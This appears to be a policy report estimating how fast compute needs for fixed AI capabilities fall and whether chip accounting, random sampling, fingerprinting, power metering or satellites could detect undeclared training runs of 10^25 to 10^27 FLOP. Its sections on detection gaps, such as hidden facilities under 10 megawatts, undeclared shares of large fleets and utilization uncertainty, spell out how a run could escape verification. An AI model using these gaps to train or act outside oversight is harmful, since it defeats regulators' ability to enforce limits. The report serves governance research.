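How fast a fixed-capability run shrinks is much less certain than how fast fleets grow. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI's best guess is that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, suggests a far higher rate, based on the cheapest models to reach each level on a set of tests.

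The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train at the end of 2026 and shows what an equally capable model would take two years later. It assumes that Google's fleet grows by a factor of 2.6 each year.

| Yearly fall in FLOP | FLOP at end of 2028 | H100s for 90 days | Share of Google's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,100 | 0.009% |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 0.004% |
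| 10 times | 10^24 | 325 | 0.0004% |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 13 | 0.00001% |

The estimates differ so much because few developers publish their training compute, and the statistical methods need strong assumptions. For example, many studies assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Test scores can also exaggerate progress if developers prepare their models for the tests.

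Much of the measured progress may come from better training data, some of which larger models generate. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained using the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Such a run needs little compute only because someone has already trained the larger model, so the first developer to reach a new capability can't save compute this way.

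Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A rate of improvement measured on growing runs may therefore be too high for a run that shrinks every year. This makes the row for 50 times the least believable, and 3 to 10 times is a more sensible range for planning.

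Within that range, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need less than 10^25 in one to two years. The law's thresholds would then no longer cover an equally capable new model.

### How much room the leading developers have

The largest training run can grow faster than the world's AI chip fleets only if its developer gets a rising share of the world's chips or uses a rising share of its own chips for the run. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading developers still have room to increase their share of the world's chips, but perhaps only for a few years.

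OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, and the world total threefold. If two companies start with 20% and both rates continue, with the companies growing fourfold a year, their share doubles in two and a half years and exceeds 80% in five. If the world total grows only 2.6 times a year, they would reach 100% in less than four years. Their growth would have to slow before then, because Google, Meta and other owners also earn money from their chips.

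Later evidence supports the first part of this argument. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, because chips get cheaper relative to their speed while rental prices have risen. But both companies are increasing their spending faster than the hyperscalers are.

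Once the leading developers have used up this room, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Josh You calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double each year, even with better chips. AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. He thinks it could keep doubling only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

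A single run can also grow by using more of its developer's chips. Astra's 100,000 Grace Blackwells equaled 14% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI could in principle have made the run seven times as large without adding chips, but only by stopping its experiments and its service to users. The largest run could grow faster than its developer's fleet for a few years, so its share of a hyperscaler's chips could rise even after OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets stop growing faster than the industry's.

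### If capital spending slows

Hyperscalers may not be able to keep increasing their spending by 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital expenditure of the five largest was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in that quarter. For fleets to grow 2.6 times a year through 2028, annual AI spending would have to rise from about $1 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

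If spending stays flat after 2026, fleets will still grow because each dollar will buy more computing power. Chip sales would rise from 33 million H100e in 2026 to 49 million in 2027 and 73 million in 2028. The world total would grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2027 and 1.7 in 2028. If spending halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, the total would still slightly more than double by the end of 2028.

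If spending stopped growing, a fixed-FLOP run would still shrink as a share of the fleet, but more slowly. At Google, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall from 0.25% of the fleet at the end of 2026 to 0.08% two years later if spending stayed flat, compared with 0.04% if spending kept growing. If spending halved, the share would fall to 0.12%.

The share of chips needed to train a model of fixed capability would fall quickly in either case, since better methods reduce it more than fleet growth does. A long slump could also slow improvement in those methods, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

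Whether the largest run's share of a fleet rises or falls depends on whose spending stops growing. A conservative scenario from Epoch AI assumes that developers finish the clusters they are already building and that investment in the largest cluster then levels off. Better chips would still let that cluster grow by a factor of 1.49 a year on constant spending, and the largest run's share of Google's fleet would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% in two years. If a developer instead kept tripling its run while the industry's spending was flat, the share would rise to 6.8%.

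### Projections to 2028

The next table shows the projected share of Google's fleet that each kind of run would use, starting from the 13 million H100e projected for the end of 2026. The central case assumes that each year fleets grow by a factor of 2.6, the FLOP needed to reach a fixed capability fall by a factor of 10, and the largest run triples in size.

| Run | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Range, end of 2028 |
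|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.02% to 0.08% |
| Fixed capability, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.00001% to 0.02% |
| Largest run, 10^27 FLOP in 2026 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 0.6% to 9% |

For the two fixed runs, the low end assumes that fleets grow 3.3 times a year, and the high end assumes flat spending. The fixed-capability range also uses Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times for better methods. For the largest run, the low end assumes that the run grows 1.6 times a year and that fleets grow fast. The high end assumes that the run grows 5 times a year and fleets grow 2.6 times a year. If the run grew 5 times a year while industry spending stayed flat, its share would be 19%, but a developer would have to pay for a run 25 times as large while the rest of the industry did not increase its spending.

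The other companies' shares are calculated from their smaller fleets. This table shows projected shares for the end of 2028 under the same assumptions, with ranges in brackets.

| Company | Fleet, million H100e | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Largest run, 9 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 88 (43 to 142) | 0.04% (0.02 to 0.08) | 0.4% (0.2 to 0.8) | 3.3% (0.6 to 9) |
| Microsoft | 62 (30 to 99) | 0.05% (0.03 to 0.11) | 0.5% (0.3 to 1.1) | 4.8% (0.8 to 13) |
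| Amazon | 44 (22 to 71) | 0.07% (0.05 to 0.15) | 0.7% (0.5 to 1.5) | 6.7% (1.2 to 19) |
| Meta | 41 (20 to 65) | 0.08% (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.8% (0.5 to 1.6) | 7.2% (1.3 to 20) |

In the central case, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2028 takes a smaller share of each fleet than a run of 10^26 FLOP did at the end of 2025. The ranges include only the uncertainty in growth, not errors in the estimates of today's fleets or in the run's assumed settings. For example, if runs become 1.4 times longer each year, the largest run's chip share at the end of 2028 is half what the table shows.

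New chips could instead raise the shares. By 2028, much of each fleet will probably be Rubin chips or their successors, so every share in the table could be up to 2.2 times as high for a developer who trains in 16 bits.

The size of individual sites limits the largest run more than the size of the fleet does. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In June 2025, the largest site had about 300,000 H100e, slightly too few for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The largest today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. In the central case, the largest run would need 2.9 million H100e, or 79% of Hyperion. In the high case, it would need 8.1 million, so the developer would have to connect several sites or train for longer.

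## Work out how exact an outside check would have to be

A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 0.16% of the chip-hours that a fleet of 5 million H100e provides in a year. An auditor who wants to rule out even one such run has to explain all but about 0.16% of the fleet's year:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified uses

The auditor can rule out the run having taken place on those chips if the remainder is smaller than the run, but can't tell whether it did if the remainder is larger.

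The next table gives, for each fleet at the end of 2025, the largest remainder that would still rule out one run a year. The last two columns show the error in public estimates of each fleet and how many runs of 10^26 FLOP would fit inside that error.

| Company | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Error in public fleet estimate | Runs of 10^26 FLOP within the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
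| Google | 0.016% | 0.16% | 1.6% | ±16% | 100 |
| Microsoft | 0.023% | 0.23% | 2.3% | ±21% | 94 |
| Amazon | 0.032% | 0.32% | 3.2% | ±22% | 69 |
| Meta | 0.035% | 0.35% | 3.5% | ±21% | 61 |

Even in the easiest case, a run of 10^27 FLOP at Meta, the public estimate is six times too coarse for an outside check. For a run of 10^25 FLOP at Google, it is a thousand times too coarse. Outsiders know even less about how each company divides its chips among uses.

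A company's own records are far better, but keeping the error to 0.16% is hard even with them. Google added about 3.6 million H100e in 2025. If its records dated each chip's first working day one day too early, the account would be off by 87 million chip-hours, more than a run of 10^26 FLOP uses.

An auditor can tolerate a larger gap when the accounting period is shorter. During its 90 days, the run takes 0.65% of Google's chip-hours, four times its share over the full year. An auditor who closes the books every quarter can tolerate a gap of 0.65% if the run falls within one quarter, or 0.33% if it falls evenly across two. Fleet growth reduces the tolerance, which for a full year falls to 0.06% with the 13 million H100e projected for Google at the end of 2026.

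### What verification proposals would count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They have to confirm that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. The second task covers known data centers, whose operators must account for their chips, as well as hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips. The proposal concerns only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. A run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 3,250 H100s three months, is near the bottom of that range.

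*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what the operator of a known data center would have to show. The operator keeps a register of its chips' work, and a verifier checks it, perhaps by re-running parts of the declared work. The operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The paper calls this "a non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying a chip's work.

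Counting the chip-hours is the easier part. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and an electricity meter on each server could show when its chips are active. It is harder to check that the declared work needed that many chip-hours. One method in Baker and colleagues assumes that the company worked efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

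If the verifier assumes 40% utilization but an honest company achieves only 35%, the verifier can account for only 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5% of the chip-hours the company used. Across Google's fleet, the unexplained 12.5% is enough for 78 runs of 10^26 FLOP. To keep the unexplained share below 0.16%, the share one such run uses, the verifier would have to distinguish 40% utilization from 39.94%.

Nobody can predict utilization that closely. Baker and colleagues note that it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Meta saw the training speed of Llama 3 vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day, even within a single job.

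Electricity measurements also leave a large gap. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that the amount of hidden computation a power reading can't rule out ranges from 5.9% to 116% of a machine's declared capacity, depending on what else the verifier knows. Even the lower figure is 37 times Google's 0.16%.

### Audited reports from the developers

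Under a newer proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), each AI company would record every workload, with its chip-hours, chip type, dates and user. The company would sort the work into categories, such as serving customers and research that makes models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be unreliable if a company were under pressure to misreport, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

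That is accurate enough for their purpose of slowing AI progress by moving computing power to other uses. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and an error of 6% would not hide such a change. Whether the audit could rule out a single training run depends on the run's size. While it lasted, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 27% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which the audit would easily reveal. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.7%, less than half the error, so the audit could miss it.

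Repeated reports would help only a little. A 90-day run spans about six of them, and if each had an independent error of 6%, averaging them would reduce the error to 2.4%, just below the run's share. But many errors would repeat in every report, such as using the wrong ratio to convert one type of chip into another.

The auditor would also need evidence that idle chips really were idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the computing power is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. The same share of Google's fleet could supply 44 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in a year.

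Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such reports, because a company could use unmonitored computing power to break almost any restriction on research. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how the company allocates its computing power. They could also ask about a particular job, which matters more for finding a training run than accurate totals do.

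### Checking a random sample

An inspector doesn't have to account for every chip to find a run. If the run occupies a fraction *f* of the chips, a check of one randomly chosen chip misses it with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks all miss is:

(1 − f)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the number of checks for a 95% chance of touching the run at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

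For a run of 10^26 FLOP at Google, *f* is 0.65% and *n* is about 460, or one chip in 11,000. The table applies the 3 / *f* rule to the other runs and fleets.

| Company | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,600 | 460 | 46 |
| Microsoft | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| Amazon | 2,300 | 230 | 23 |
| Meta | 2,100 | 210 | 21 |

These numbers assume that the inspector picks chips at random from a complete list. A run's chips usually sit close together, so picking buildings at random and then checking many chips in each is much less likely to find the run. If a fleet had 50 equal sites and the run was at one of them, an inspector who visited ten at random would have at most a 20% chance of finding it, however many chips they checked at each.

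The checks also have to take place during the run. If the inspector spreads them over a whole year, a check finds the run only if the inspector examines one of the run's chips while the run is using it. The chance of that is the chip-hour share, 0.16% per check, so the inspector needs about 1,870 checks. Doing 460 every quarter takes nearly as many, 1,840 a year.

Finally, the inspector has to recognize the run. If a check identifies training only half the time, the inspector has to check 920 chips instead of 460. A large laboratory also trains many models at once, so for each chip that was training something, the inspector would have to find out which job it was running and how many FLOP that job had used in total. Of 460 chips picked at random from Google's fleet, about 210 would be doing DeepMind's work, and on average only three would belong to the run.

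### Shavit's inspection scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to meet the last two conditions. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, which inspectors could read after the run had ended. The developer would have to keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would test whether the training it describes could have produced the fingerprints. If it could, they would know how large the run was.

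The number of chips to inspect in each period is at least:

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−r × M))) × M / T

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the FLOP one chip does per day, *T* is the length of the run in days, *C* is the number of chips in the fleet, *r* is the number of fingerprints each chip saves per day, and *M* is the number of days between inspections. H / (a × T) is the number of chips in the run, so dividing it by *C* gives the same *f* as before. The term with *r* is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint between inspections. With one fingerprint every ten days and inspections every 30 days, that chance is 95%.

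With Shavit's settings, detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP in a fleet of 5 million H100s requires about 3,800 inspections a year, twice the 1,870 calculated above. The number is higher mainly because Shavit cautiously assumes that chips work at full speed, so the run needs fewer of them and is harder to find. Shavit also accepts a 90% chance of detection instead of 95%, which partly offsets the increase. At 40% utilization and a 95% chance, the formula gives 1,970, and the remaining difference comes from chips that saved no fingerprint.

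Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal threshold. A fingerprint proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the threshold, so a run that stopped just above the threshold would leave almost no evidence. To be sure of catching runs of 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would have to do the calculation for half that amount, which doubles the number of inspections.

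The checks would still need only a modest staff. Shavit estimated that finding runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock of about 30 million H100 equivalents. For the 53 million projected for the end of 2026, the same calculation gives about 410 inspectors for 10^25 FLOP and 41 for 10^26.

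The difficulty is the equipment. Shavit noted in 2023 that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that owners might not be able to add them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that many verification technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested". Without trustworthy logs on the chips, inspectors would have to rely on the company's job records or visit during the run.

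### A hidden building and a hidden share

Even perfect sampling covers only the chips on the inspector's list. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows two terms from arms control. *Completeness* means that inspectors know about every chip that could train a model, so it fails if there is a hidden building. *Correctness* means that the known chips do what their owner declared, so it fails if a hyperscaler's known fleet is partly used for an undeclared run.

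Satellites can readily detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, so a building can give physical evidence of a training run. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 FLOP spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s, which would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. The 32,500 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 52 megawatts, also well above the detectable level if they had their own building.

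The same chips inside Google's fleet would give no such evidence. The buildings are already known, and the chips would draw about as much power running experiments or serving users as they would in a training run. A satellite image can't show which of these the chips are doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that unconcealed facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, which draw 10 megawatts. A data center of that size needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for such a small building. The figure rests on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier missed four facilities, all below 10 megawatts. If the owner actively hides the facility, they can't rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would escape detection, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

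At the standard settings, a facility with 10,000 H100e would need 292 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A facility with 100,000 would need 29 days for the same run and 292 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. So the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten can't exclude are large enough for both runs within a year.

Much less is also publicly known about which buildings house AI chips than about who owns them. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would probably find more. Buildings can be hard to find, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, and a training run can use several data centers at once.

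Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden buildings a harder problem than known chips. They expect inspectors to be able to control known chips, even when the limit on a run's size is low, because inspectors would monitor each chip and could shut down a whole facility if doubts remained. This assumes constant physical access, cameras and measurements on the chips' power and network connections, which no government has at a hyperscaler today. For an outsider with only public information, a hidden share of a known fleet is harder to find than a hidden building of the same size.

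### Few owners, large fleets

Whether concentrated ownership of chips makes monitoring easy depends on the method of checking. A regulator has to reach agreement with only a few companies, but each training run could be too small a share of a large fleet to detect.

If 50 companies each have 100,000 H100e, a run of 10^26 FLOP at one of them uses 8% of that company's yearly chip-hours. A check that relies on totals can rule out such a run if it accounts for those chip-hours to within 8%. If the 50 companies merge into one with 5 million H100e, the check has to be accurate to within 0.16%, which is 50 times more exact.

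Sampling, by contrast, takes as many checks for the 50 separate companies as for the merged one. By the 3 / *f* rule, each of the 50 needs about nine checks during the run, and the total is 460 either way. In both cases, inspectors check one chip in 10,800, because the rate depends on the number of chips in the run, not the size of the fleet. The world's stock at the end of 2025 would have needed about 1,850 checks every 90 days, and the stock projected for the end of 2026 would need about 4,900.

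Concentration therefore helps inspectors who can examine chips and job records, because they have fewer companies to visit, though just as many checks to do. It doesn't help researchers who have only sales data and published accounts, which is all that nearly everyone outside the companies has for now.

### Runs that the public learned about late

Large runs have stayed out of public view for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, announced it in March 2023, and has never published the model's training compute.

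Anthropic's record of pretraining loss is a newer example. The charts the company published on 4 December 2026 include three points marked as internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, none of the three had been released, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The public thus learned of the August model about four months late. OpenAI's similar chart, from 22 November, also included an unreleased model from that month.

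Three points don't necessarily mean three separate runs. Nesov thinks both companies often keep training an existing model, in which case some of the points may be later versions of the same model. Anthropic's charts also don't show how many FLOP each model took.

The delays in these cases show that a training run can go unnoticed by journalists and researchers for months, but not that it can go unnoticed by a government. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's training and knew about GPT-4 long before its release. Governments may have known about any of these models through confidential notices, voluntary briefings or intelligence work, none of which would be public.

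### The dispute of December 2026

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP started an argument about whether counting chips can still enforce a limit on AI. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements, using Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, as the example. As backslashN summarizes it, Plan A would make advances in training methods public because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less computing power than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that a pause in AI development then could not last as long.

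Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities require. In Nesov's example, Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods available later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov guessed both the size of the run and the efficiency gain.

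On those figures, Nesov is right about the present, since satellites could still detect a separate building for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP if nobody concealed it. But backslashN's worry could become justified within about a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods reduce the FLOP needed tenfold in a year. If so, training a model as good as Fable 5.0 would take 3,250 H100s, which would draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

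Checks on known fleets would also become harder. At the end of 2026, an inspector would need about 1,200 random checks to find a run of 10^26 FLOP in Google's projected fleet. A year later, training an equally capable model would take a tenth as many FLOP and the fleet would be 2.6 times as large, so the inspector would need about 31,000 checks.

A limit on something other than FLOP might keep up better with improving methods. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods lower the loss for the same FLOP, so a loss limit would cover a small but efficient run that a FLOP threshold misses, though it would not cover gains from reinforcement learning. Inspectors can measure loss only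 for models they know about, so someone would still have to check the chips for undeclared runs.
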